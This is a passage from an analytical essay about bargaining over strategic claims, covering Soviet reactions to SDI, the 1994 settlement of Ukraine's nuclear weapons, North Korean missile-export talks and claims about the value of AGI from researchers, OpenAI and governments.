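The Soviet leadership had this advice but still funded a large programme. On 15 July 1985 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two groups of projects: D-20, which covered ground-based defences, including a new system around Moscow, and SK-1000, which covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defence, but the decision did not require deployment.

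Podvig found that most of the projects were older than the decision. The ministry that built missiles and spacecraft included almost all of the country's launchers and satellites in SK-1000, along with the Mir space station, probably to protect their funding. Space mines and a new ground-launched satellite interceptor were among the few real additions. Much of what looked like a rival to SDI was work that the ministries had wanted to do before Reagan's 1983 speech.

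Five months later Velikhov told reporters in Moscow that the country was "not getting involved in any adventures" of the Star Wars kind, as the American press called SDI. He added that the Soviet response would be twice as cost-effective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. Gorbachev did not publicly acknowledge similar Soviet research until a week before the December 1987 Washington summit. A counterparty's dismissal of a claim can be as easy to make as the claim itself. American analysts paid little attention to the public scorn because Soviet negotiators still demanded limits on SDI at every meeting.

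### Ten years and one word

Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed a package in which each side would halve its strategic weapons, both would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and both would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. He had earlier asked for fifteen. The table follows the texts in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986).

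| Proposal | Missile defence | Cuts in offensive weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 11 October | No withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for ten years; no testing in space, only in laboratories | Half of strategic weapons, proposed separately |
| American, 12 October | Only work the ABM Treaty permits for five years, then five more while cuts continue; free to deploy afterwards | Half of strategic weapons by 1991, all ballistic missiles five years later |
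| Soviet, 12 October | As on 11 October | Half of strategic weapons by 1991, all of them by 1996 |
| American, final | No withdrawal for ten years; testing that the ABM Treaty permits; free to deploy afterwards | Half of strategic weapons by 1991, all ballistic missiles by 1996 |

In the last session, Reagan asked whether they might eliminate every nuclear weapon within the ten years, and Gorbachev was willing. They still disagreed about whether the United States had to keep its SDI research in the laboratory. The two governments read the ABM Treaty differently on how much testing it allowed, and Reagan would not accept wording that settled the question against him. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan asks Gorbachev not to turn down a historic agreement over one word. Gorbachev replies that it is a matter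 of principle, and that he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space.

Reagan said that opponents at home would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people, and Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he destroyed missiles while the Americans prepared a system to deploy in 1996. On the Velikhov commission's estimate, though, a ban on space tests until 1996 would have ended about four years before anyone was likely to have a prototype beam weapon. The ban would have done more to slow simpler interceptors. Even so, by insisting on it, Gorbachev was giving up large missile cuts to delay a system that his scientists thought he could defeat cheaply.

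Reagan's refusal shows that he meant what he said about SDI, since he gave up an agreement he wanted very much. Klein reports that he wrote in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." But his refusal did not make the lasers more likely to work.

Reagan had also offered something like a contingent payment, a promise to share the defence with the Soviet Union once it existed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he repeated the offer in the final session. A sincere promise would have removed much of the danger that only one side would have a shield. Gorbachev had dismissed the idea as ridiculous, saying that the Americans would not even share milking machines. The National Security Archive (2006) suggests that he should have accepted, because the United States would then have had to keep the promise or explain why not. But Gorbachev would have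 been destroying missiles in the meantime, relying on a future president to keep Reagan's word. His adviser Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their terms required "an exceptional level of trust".

### Untying the package

Two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that there would be "only the package", according to notes at the National Security Archive. The Politburo also asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. By 30 October it was discussing a softer position, allowing tests in the air and on the ground but not in space, which the diplomat Andrei Gromyko considered a serious concession. The softer position did not help, because the American secretary of state, George Shultz, declined in November to discuss what the treaty allowed, and the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales was about to weaken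 Reagan.

A Soviet memorandum of January 1987 covered the case in which both sides halved their forces and the United States then abandoned all the treaties. Having a plan for that case made it easier to accept cuts without a promise about SDI. On 26 February the Politburo decided to "untie the package" and seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. According to notes at the National Security Archive, Yegor Ligachev, one of the Politburo's more conservative members, argued that cutting these missiles immediately would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defence, and Gorbachev agreed.

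Soviet leaders had a good reason to want the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty whatever happened to SDI. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe had been a mistake, because it let the United States put Pershing II missiles within five minutes' flight of Moscow. He compared the Pershings to a gun held to the head. At the Washington summit in December 1987, where the two leaders signed the treaty, Reagan said he intended to deploy SDI. Gorbachev answered, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." The Velikhov commission had said much the same about the beam weapons four years earlier.

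In August 1987, between the February decision and the summit, the Soviet leadership approved two programmes of countermeasures against SDI. Most of the projects used proven technology, and engineers could build the results into missiles due in the mid-1990s. The programmes were contingency plans in case the United States left the ABM Treaty or the talks on strategic weapons failed, and the Soviet Union never carried out the main one. Podvig thinks they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts. In the invented example, the planner who fears a defence needs 15,000 warheads, but he could cut to 5,000 and wait if he could build better missiles faster than the Americans could build the defence.

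The Soviet Union linked cuts in the larger strategic weapons to limits on SDI for longer. CIA analysts predicted in November 1987 that Moscow would insist on clear limits on SDI before signing a treaty to cut those weapons. A footnote to their paper recorded a dissenting view that Congress and the public were so opposed to parts of SDI that the Soviets would not need to insist. The Soviet Union dropped the condition in 1989. By then, the United States had reduced its commitment to the programme.

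### Why the discount arrived late

One reason is that the expert reports did not give the sceptics a policy. The experts doubted that directed-energy weapons would work soon but recommended continuing research on them, and the defence industry could cite that recommendation when asking for money. Podvig found that people in the industry did not normally consider whether a weapon would make the nuclear balance less stable. Political and military leaders who had such doubts had no alternative to offer in the summer of 1985, when the United States was also debating whether to stop observing an earlier treaty on strategic arms.

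The Soviet armed forces had their own reasons to be cautious about dismissing SDI. Soviet doctrine treated offence and defence as connected, and the general staff feared surprise attack. One general said that an attack from space could come in nanoseconds and leave no time for decisions. Taking SDI too seriously would lose the country some money and an arms agreement, but wrongly dismissing it might mean losing the country itself. Similar caution would make sense for a government facing a rival's claims about AGI, and its advice would probably come from agencies with their own AI programmes to fund.

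Gorbachev had little experience of nuclear questions. Zubok points out in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that he had been a party secretary in a farming region and came to them late in life. He had led the country for four months when the July 1985 decision came up. In March 1986 he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?", and said they should overcome their obsession with it without ignoring the danger. Seven months later he let the Reykjavik agreement fail over laboratory testing. The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet institute for space science, said afterwards, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

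Westwick attributes part of the delay to Gorbachev's weak position. Until 1987 Gorbachev had to satisfy the security ministries and build support for each decision separately. That year he purged the Defence Ministry, and he reshaped the Politburo in 1988. Some accounts instead credit the change in policy to the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, who returned from internal exile in December 1986 and argued publicly in February 1987 against tying arms cuts to SDI. Westwick doubts that one man could have changed the policy, since Soviet opposition to SDI lasted for another two years.

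The history of the Skif-DM spacecraft shows how slowly the leaders' priorities changed what the ministries did. The 1985 decisions rushed it towards an early launch as a test bed for a laser weapon. After Reykjavik, officials saw that testing a space weapon would embarrass a government that was trying to ban such weapons, and in February 1987 they cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo allowed the launch only at the last moment, in May, and a guidance failure sent the craft into the Pacific. By September work on its successor had stopped. As late as 1989 and 1990, the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end an anti-satellite project, but the industry kept it alive, partly by arguing that it would be useful in negotiations.

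In 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the link between SDI and strategic arms without the approval of the five agencies that usually settled arms-control positions. Most of the resistance had come from three of them, including the Defence Ministry and the KGB. The scientists' estimate of SDI had changed much less since 1983 than the officials who had to act on it.

### Whether SDI won concessions

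Some people believe that SDI, though it never worked as a defence, was an effective threat because the Soviet Union knew it could not afford to compete. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has long thought it played some role in ending the Cold War. The Politburo's own discussions give this view some support. On 8 October 1986, according to notes that National Review reprinted from *Der Spiegel*, Gorbachev said that the arms race was overloading the economy and that "if they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished". The CIA had also received a report of a fivefold increase in Soviet funding for research on space defence in 1984.

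Podvig's documents support this view less well. If the Soviet Union had mainly wanted to stop SDI, one would expect it to have offered some concessions on missiles in exchange, but when the talks resumed its positions were essentially those of 1983. Few of the Soviet projects approved in 1985 were new and most never got beyond paper research, so he doubts that they measurably strained the economy. Soviet officials said little about shifting military money to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions on SDI. The programme also led Soviet engineers to begin designing new missiles to get past it, the opposite of what its supporters had expected.

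The strongest evidence for the rival view is Reykjavik, where Gorbachev offered very deep cuts and asked for limits on SDI in return. But in January 1986 he had already proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and he repeated that goal to the officials preparing for the summit, so SDI was probably not what made him willing to cut. To get those cuts, the United States would have had to accept limits on SDI, which Reagan would not do. The concessions it obtained in 1987 came after Moscow had dropped its demand for limits on SDI. They included the destruction of the SS-23, a newly deployed Soviet missile (National Security Archive, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*, 2019).

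Podvig concludes that SDI was an obstacle to disarmament and did not help to end the Cold War. The first claim seems well supported, but the second is harder to establish. Kataev's papers come mainly from the defence-industry side of the government, and nobody can know how quickly Gorbachev would have moved on intermediate-range missiles if he had not first failed to get his package. Fear of an expensive new arms race may also have made him more eager for agreements in general. Whether or not SDI helped to end the Cold War, Westwick is right that the Soviet fixation on it gave the Americans more leverage, even though the system did not exist.

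## Ukraine's nuclear weapons, 1991–1994

Unlike the American defence that Soviet negotiators had spent years bargaining over, the weapons Ukraine inherited when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 already existed. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011) counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and some 1,900 strategic warheads, considerably more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine also held about 2,500 tactical warheads, which are meant for shorter ranges. Steven Pifer helped the United States negotiate the removal of the strategic weapons, so his history is a participant's account.

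In July 1990, four years after the Chornobyl reactor disaster, Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, declared that the republic would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. In January 1992 Serhiy Holovaty, a member of the Rada's foreign affairs commission, indicated that his fellow deputies still expected something in return for giving up the weapons, though he did not specify what: "They know that they must get something for them" (quoted in Skootsky 1995, *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991–1994*).

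### What Kyiv asked for

Ukraine first tried to use the weapons as leverage in March 1992, when President Leonid Kravchuk stopped sending tactical warheads to Russia because he had no guarantee that the Russians were destroying them. He resumed the transfers within about a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. By early May the tactical warheads had left Ukraine, and nobody had settled whether Ukraine would receive anything for the uranium inside them.

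Later that month Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a party to the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) and committed it to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. Kravchuk promised separately to eliminate all the strategic weapons within seven years. A senior Ukrainian official told Pifer that from then on only the terms were in question. According to Pifer, the government wanted to know who would protect Ukraine once the weapons were gone; how it would get the value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which Russia could dilute into reactor fuel; who would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers; and how, where and under what conditions the destruction would take place.

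The claims grew during 1993. In April, 162 of the Rada's 450 deputies signed a statement calling Ukraine a nuclear state, and in July the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons. Some deputies wanted to keep the 46 newer missiles, the SS-24s, for up to 14 years. In September, Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a settlement at Massandra in Crimea. Russia would turn the warheads' uranium into reactor fuel for Ukraine, less the cost of converting it, and would cancel $2.5 billion of energy debts in return for Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet. The deal collapsed almost at once, amid complaints in Kyiv that Kravchuk had given up too much.

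On 18 November 1993 the Rada ratified START I with conditions that excluded much of the treaty. Its resolution (Supreme Rada of Ukraine, 1993) declared all nuclear weapons on Ukrainian territory to be state property and rejected the article of the Lisbon Protocol on joining the NPT. It agreed to eliminate only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads. The Los Angeles Times (1993) put this at 63 missiles and 520 warheads, which left Ukraine with 113 missiles and 720 warheads to bargain over later. Ukraine would move towards non-nuclear status if the nuclear powers guaranteed never to attack it, threaten it or put economic pressure on it. It also wanted "sufficient" foreign money for dismantling and compensation for the value of the warheads' components, including those in the tactical weapons it had already given up.

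The deputies did not name a sum or define sufficient aid or fair compensation, so Ukraine could have called any offer inadequate. The *Statement by the Government of the Russian Federation* (1993) accused Ukraine of a "gross violation" of its obligations, and President Clinton telephoned Kravchuk to express concern. But the Rada had also, in effect, given the negotiators a list of conditions. A Western diplomat cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine Sends Mixed Signals On Participation in Arms Accord* said these had largely shaped the agreement that followed.

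### What Ukraine could do with the weapons

How much Ukraine could hold out for depended on what it could do without a deal. Soon after independence, officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which ran the missiles, spent a day with officials from the foreign and defence ministries discussing an independent nuclear force. Ukraine would need a way to control and launch the missiles. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would reach the end of it by the late 1990s. Ukraine did not produce tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time, and it had no test site or test data to check that ageing warheads still worked. The group concluded that the difficulties would be daunting and that a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions.

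The government kept this review secret. Pifer suggests that publishing it might have weakened Kyiv's bargaining position by revealing what Fearon would call private information. Other governments could still guess much of it. Russian factories had built and still maintained the 130 older missiles, the SS-19s, and everyone knew that the Ukrainian economy was collapsing. Bivings (2023), in *Why Ukraine doesn't have nuclear weapons*, gives inflation above 10,000 per cent in 1993 and a fall in production of as much as half since 1990.

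Officials in Moscow and Kyiv said that a launch needed orders from both the Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, who once showed a visitor an envelope that he said held the launch codes. But his aide Anton Buteiko told the Rada's sceptics, "The push button is in Moscow." American officials thought that Ukraine might become able to launch alone, though they considered Russian warnings about this overstated. In the autumn of 1993 they were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the warheads in storage. The Russians had removed the firing devices as a precaution.

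Ukraine physically held the weapons and could refuse to hand them over, but it could not count on using them. Possession still gave it a bargaining position, because Russia would not bring START I into force until Ukraine joined the NPT, and the United States wanted the treaty's cuts. But each year of delay brought the warheads closer to expiry and made the threat to keep them less credible. The uranium would not expire, so it was the natural thing to price.

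In November 1994, the new president, Leonid Kuchma, publicly told the Rada that merely creating a system to maintain the weapons safely would cost $10 billion to $30 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The Moscow Times' *West Welcomes Kiev Into Nuclear Treaty* reported his figure as up to $30 billion over ten years. Deputies took him seriously because he had once run the factory that built missiles and had earlier opposed joining the NPT. Kuchma had a reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to win a vote, but his range agrees with what the officers had said in private. The Ukrainian Academy of Sciences put the cost of a nuclear reprocessing cycle alone at $3 billion, according to the National Security Archive.

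### The settlement of January 1994

After Massandra failed, the United States joined the talks directly, and American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators settled most of the remaining issues in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994. Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow on 14 January. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. The table shows what it received in return.

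| Part of the claim | Basis for the price | What Ukraine received |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the strategic warheads | Market for reactor fuel | Fuel rods from Russia, worth about $1 billion |
| Uranium in the tactical warheads removed in 1992 | Same market, then bargaining over debt | Russia's cancellation of $400–520 million in debt |
| Dismantling missiles, silos and bombers | Cost of the work | At least $175 million from the United States |
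| Security | None | Assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain |

The uranium in the warheads had a price because Russia had agreed in February 1993 to dilute 500 tons of weapons uranium and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. American officials told the Russians that Ukraine must get a fair share. The three governments did not need to agree on who owned the warheads. Russia argued that Ukraine could not both own nuclear weapons and join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. The Americans mostly avoided the question, but held that Ukraine was entitled to the uranium's economic value regardless. Ukraine received nothing for the plutonium in some warheads because plutonium had no legal commercial use.

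To start the exchange, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads in the same period. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money, so the United States advanced it $60 million, to be deducted from American payments for Russian uranium. Warheads and fuel were to move at the same time, so each side could stop if the other did.

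Ukraine insisted on payment for the tactical warheads too. The Russians were willing to cancel some of Ukraine's $1.5 billion to $2 billion debt for natural gas, which they had little prospect of collecting. But they would not say so in public, because other former Soviet republics had also returned tactical weapons and might ask for the same. Ukraine wanted to keep secret its promise to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996, because the Rada might object to such an early date. The Americans suggested that the presidents put both promises in private letters. A month later, Russia and Ukraine agreed on a write-off of $400 million to $520 million.

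The priced parts of the settlement total about $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion, most of it from Russia. Vyacheslav Chornovil, leader of the nationalist Rukh movement, complained that Ukraine was selling its property "practically for free". His complaint can be tested against a much larger valuation in a 2025 Kyiv Post opinion article, which priced the arsenal by what it would have cost to build, at $40 million for each strategic warhead in 1994 dollars. Adding missiles, bombers, bases and nuclear material brings the article's total to about $290 billion in 2025 money. The uranium settlement was worth a little over $500,000 a warhead, less than a seventieth of the article's $40 million.

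That article also itemised the arsenal, so splitting a claim into parts does not by itself keep the price down. The negotiators also asked what each part would sell for or what it would cost somebody to supply. No lawful buyer would have paid $40 million for a Soviet warhead nearing the end of its life, and the cost of building it had no bearing on what Ukraine would lose by giving it up. The article also suggests that the United States saved up to $840 billion by avoiding a four-year war between Russia and a nuclear Ukraine. This estimate treats one possible future as certain, a method that can produce a figure of any size.

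Ukraine's hopes of wider aid probably mattered as much as the itemised payments. Kravchuk told deputies that Clinton had promised to double American economic aid, which had been $155 million in 1993. By March 1994 the United States intended to provide $700 million, including the money for dismantling. When the Rada voted on the NPT that November, the Los Angeles Times reported that $4 billion in promised Western aid depended on the outcome. Russia also threatened to stop deliveries of reactor fuel if Ukraine did not ratify the treaty. The Rada approved it by 301 votes to 8.

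### Washington's part in the price

Pifer thinks that by concentrating so heavily on the weapons, the United States may well have made them seem more valuable as a bargaining chip to some Ukrainians. In 1993, a State Department intelligence adviser had a sign on his desk that read, "It's the nukes, stupid." Until that summer, the United States would not provide dismantling aid before the Rada ratified the Lisbon Protocol, and its terms for a charter on relations between the two countries effectively delayed any visit by Kravchuk to Washington until Ukraine had joined the NPT. Kyiv had little evidence that the Americans would care about Ukraine once the warheads were gone.

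A seller learns something about the most a buyer will pay from how badly the buyer wants the goods. If the other side treats every other issue as secondary, the claimant has a reason to ask for more, even if it had planned to give the weapons up anyway.

The United States then changed its approach. In June 1993 it offered to start paying once Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles, and in October the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, went to Kyiv and spent much of his time discussing economic reform and American help with it. Pifer thinks it was no coincidence that agreement followed this visit. But less than a month after Christopher left, the Rada passed its most demanding resolution. In December, Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalist party did well in Russia's parliamentary elections, which gave Ukraine a new reason to hurry because officials in Kyiv worried about facing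 Moscow without Western support. Christopher's visit probably helped, but it is hard to separate its effect from the election's.

### The part without a price

Ukraine had wanted a security treaty, but when Deputy Foreign Minister Borys Tarasyuk proposed one in July 1993, the Americans resisted strongly. It would have needed Senate approval, and they did not want an obligation like the one they had to NATO allies. James Baker, the secretary of state under the first President Bush, had also feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. He agreed to offer assurances after his officials pointed out that they could reuse promises the United States had already made to every non-nuclear NPT member and to the European signatories of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act.

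The English text deliberately used "assurance", which commits a government to less than "guarantee" does. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the American delegation read a statement into the negotiating record that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts was to have the sense of the English "assurance". The other delegations confirmed this. According to the Clinton Library's record of the presidents' meeting (1994), one of the speakers still said that Russia and the United States would give "full guarantees of security".

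In December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Memorandum on Security Assurances, usually called the Budapest Memorandum. They reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from using force or economic coercion against it, and not attack it with nuclear weapons. They would seek action by the UN Security Council, where all three have a veto, if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. They would consult if a question arose about any of these commitments. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it.

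Like the promise of peaceful explosions in Article V of the NPT, the assurances required little at the time of the governments that made them. They were also the only part of the settlement that Ukraine could not enforce by withholding something. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads, and in May 1996 an argument over the debt write-off nearly delayed the last shipments. After the final trains left on 31 May, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold, but the assurances were supposed to last indefinitely. A state that gave up its AGI option could face the same difficulty, because it might need others to keep their promises long after it had lost its main means of enforcing them.

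In the late 1990s Ukraine also transferred bombers and SS-19 missiles to Russia, usually in return for the cancellation of more debt. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed separatist uprising in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it invaded the whole country. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* describes the security assurances Ukraine had received as "nice words that lacked real teeth". Clinton said in April 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. Bivings finds it difficult to imagine that Russia would have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine, and adds that Russia has probably attacked the country with some of the weapons Ukraine gave up.

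There were warning signs during the talks. In July 1993 the Russian parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the main port in Crimea, was Russian. Yuri Kostenko, a Ukrainian minister who had negotiated with the Russians, said that the warheads deterred Russian imperial pressure. Some officials in the Bush administration had also wanted Ukraine to keep a nuclear force as a hedge against a resurgent Russia, though nobody openly challenged Baker when he disagreed. Ukraine had an obvious incentive to overstate its fears, but that did not make them false, as with the Russian warning of July 1914.

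Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Ukrainian official in 1994 saw a one in twenty chance of a Russian invasion within thirty years, which would cost the country $500 billion. The expected loss is $25 billion, about fifteen times the value of the items the negotiators priced. The chance is 500 times Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000, so his rule would not justify ignoring it. The negotiators priced the uranium to within a few hundred million dollars but left protection against invasion, the largest item in this example, to the Budapest Memorandum, which repeated existing promises.

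Keeping the weapons would have been a sound alternative only if it had reduced the risk of invasion enough to justify the cost. At Kuchma's lowest figure, $10 billion for roughly the first decade, the weapons would have had to remove two-fifths of that risk to break even. At his highest figure, even removing the whole risk would not have been enough. Neither calculation includes the aid and trade Ukraine would have lost, or the chance that Russia would have attacked sooner to stop Ukraine from gaining control of the weapons.

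Pifer made this reply in a Brookings commentary on 13 January 2014, a few weeks before Russian troops took over Crimea. He wrote that keeping the arsenal was never a real option, because the warheads would soon have expired and Ukraine could neither refurbish nor replace them. Ukraine might have kept a few for a time at enormous cost, with growing doubts about whether they were safe or would work. Russia would have applied every kind of pressure, and Ukraine would have faced Russia without international support in a crisis. He noted that Ukraine had never invoked the Budapest Memorandum, even when Russia used trade sanctions in 2013 to discourage it from signing an agreement with the European Union.

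Pifer's technical argument does not depend on later events. The warheads Ukraine held in 1991 would have been useless well before 2014, so a nuclear deterrent against the invasion would have required a new weapons industry, built during an economic collapse and probably under sanctions. His political judgement has held up less well. In 2011 he wrote that few people in the early 1990s saw a risk of a major military clash between Russia and Ukraine, and that the weapons would therefore have brought Ukraine little or no benefit. If the chance of war was one in four rather than one in twenty, the expected loss in the invented example rises to $125 billion, and a deterrent that worked would have been worth $30 billion.

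Critics can object to the terms without arguing that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. Kostenko argues in his memoirs that Ukraine could have got more for them. One possibility was for the United States and Britain to promise specified quantities of arms and money if anyone invaded. A promise of $50 billion in aid, with a 2 per cent chance of having to pay, has an expected cost of $1 billion. As with Article V, the side that thought an invasion more likely, here Ukraine, would have valued the promise at more than that. The United States did send aid after the invasion, about $100 billion by the Kyiv Post's account, but Russian leaders had no American promise of it to weigh beforehand.

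A promise of arms may not have been possible. Congress might have refused to back it, Russia might have left the talks, and Baker's fear of similar requests from other republics was reasonable. It might also have failed to deter Russia. But the negotiators do not seem to have tried it. They discounted Ukraine's fear so heavily that they offered only to restate old commitments. Ukraine, whose economy was in ruins and whose weapons were losing value, accepted.

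### North Korea's billion dollars a year

In talks with the United States that began in 1996, North Korea's negotiators said they would stop exporting missiles only if the Americans made up for the lost income. By the July 2000 round in Kuala Lumpur, they were asking for up to $1 billion a year. The Americans refused, on the principle that nobody should pay a country to stop doing something it should not be doing, and offered progress towards normal economic relations instead.

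The Americans could not check North Korea's figure for lost export income, though income sounds easier to price than security. North Korea and its customers kept their sales secret, and most outside estimates of its earnings were well below $1 billion a year. Annual payments also had no natural end. Ukraine could hand over each warhead only once, and inspectors could watch the Russians take it apart, but North Korea would have kept its missile factories and could have threatened every year to start selling again. Other exporters would have learned that they could get money by threatening to sell missiles.

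The refusal did lower the asking price. By the autumn of 2000, North Korea was willing to discuss non-cash compensation, which suggests that its reservation price had been lower than a billion dollars a year. But Clinton left office before the two sides reached an agreement, and his successor did not resume the talks where he had left off. In December 2002, Spanish forces in the Arabian Sea boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen.

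## What is claimed for AGI, and what the claimants' conduct shows

North Korea named a figure for its missile exports, which outsiders could compare with their own estimates. The figures for AGI come from a researcher and from companies raising money, while governments have talked about winning without saying what it would be worth. But a government that wanted to call its AGI option priceless would probably borrow these claims, and a counterparty could check them against what the claimants have done since.

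### Fourteen quadrillion dollars

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley (not the Russell who wrote *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*), estimated the value of AGI for a US Senate subcommittee in his *Written Testimony* (2023). He supposed that AGI raised everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would take roughly a tenfold increase in world output. He put the net present value of that future income (its worth today) at about $14 quadrillion. A year later, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) gave about $15 quadrillion as the minimum cash value and said the true figure was probably far higher.

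World output was about $100 trillion in 2023, so a tenfold increase would add about $900 trillion a year. A permanent income of that size is worth $14 quadrillion at a discount rate of about 6.4 per cent, if it starts at once and is certain. If it started 20 years later, its present value at the same rate would be about $4 quadrillion. These figures cover the whole world, and a country that received a quarter of the delayed gain would have about $1 quadrillion.

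Even that claim is near-infinite for practical purposes, because a 1 per cent chance of the payoff has an expected value of $10 trillion, more than any coalition could plausibly raise. But a state that only delays its work loses only part of that sum. At a discount rate of 6.4 per cent, a year's delay reduces the present value by about 6 per cent, so a state with a 1 per cent chance would lose about $600 billion in expectation for each year it waited. That is still an enormous sum, but rich governments could conceivably share it.

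Russell's figure measures wealth rather than power. He thought AGI could greatly reduce conflict over the means of living, though it cannot create land or raw materials, and richer societies might compete harder for them. One country could therefore enjoy most of the $14 quadrillion without taking it from another, so the figure gives a counterparty little reason to fear the claimant. Russell also had no restraint to offer in a negotiation. He compared the prize to a magnet that pulls harder as it gets closer, and he wanted Congress to regulate the companies pursuing it.

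### Companies with shares to sell

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a larger claim to an audience of investors in the spring of 2019, when an interviewer asked him how the company would make money. According to Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Altman replied that OpenAI had no idea. It had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. According to TechCrunch, he said at the same event that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", which would be too much for one group of investors to own. A light cone is everything that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach.

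When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. It promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. This settled in advance who would get the largest payoffs if they ever came, so the two sides didn't need to agree on what AGI was worth. The investors seem to have accepted the cap with little resistance, which suggests that they didn't count on larger payoffs, though they may also have had no better terms on offer.

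OpenAI has now removed its cap on investors' returns. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes a letter of May 2025 in which Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort". Under the structure OpenAI announced that October, stockholders hold ordinary equity and share proportionally in any rise in value. The same month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said he did not expect AI to be "a winner-take-all market or even close to it". A state that cites his light cone claim in a negotiation is therefore relying on someone who now expects several winners. The change may also show that investors had come to care about payoffs above the cap. Obsolete reports that those in the last two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not shed its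 nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

Without a cap, OpenAI's share price is better evidence of what investors think the grand payoff is worth. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who gave OpenAI a one-in-ten chance of capturing a tenth of Russell's $14 quadrillion should value it at about $140 trillion, before allowing for risk or delay. The reported valuation is a hundredth of that. This is weak evidence about a state's payoff, however, because competition could pass most of the gains to customers, and a government could tax or seize much of the rest.

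Merchant argues that OpenAI mentions AGI most when it needs money or better publicity. It put the term at the centre of its charter in 2018, soon after announcing Elon Musk's departure, and used it again when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused the company of imitating her voice, OpenAI announced a new model on its "path to AGI". One exception is the January 2023 announcement of a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft, which did not mention AGI explicitly. Merchant accepts that many of the people involved sincerely believe in the risks, but says the talk serves as marketing regardless.

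His description of a company with a story and no business model no longer fits. OpenAI was then projecting $3.4 billion in annualised revenue, and The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026. A company with that much revenue could still exaggerate what comes next, but customers are already paying for what it sells.

### What governments have said

The most famous statement by a head of state came from Vladimir Putin, in a lesson to open the Russian school year. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that he said whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that a monopoly would be strongly undesirable, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. Russia was not the leader, and a country that expects to come second has good reason to speak against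 monopolies. Russia has since spent far more on its war in Ukraine than on AI.

American statements are about winning. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House described a race for "global dominance" and said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That November President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, according to CBS News, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

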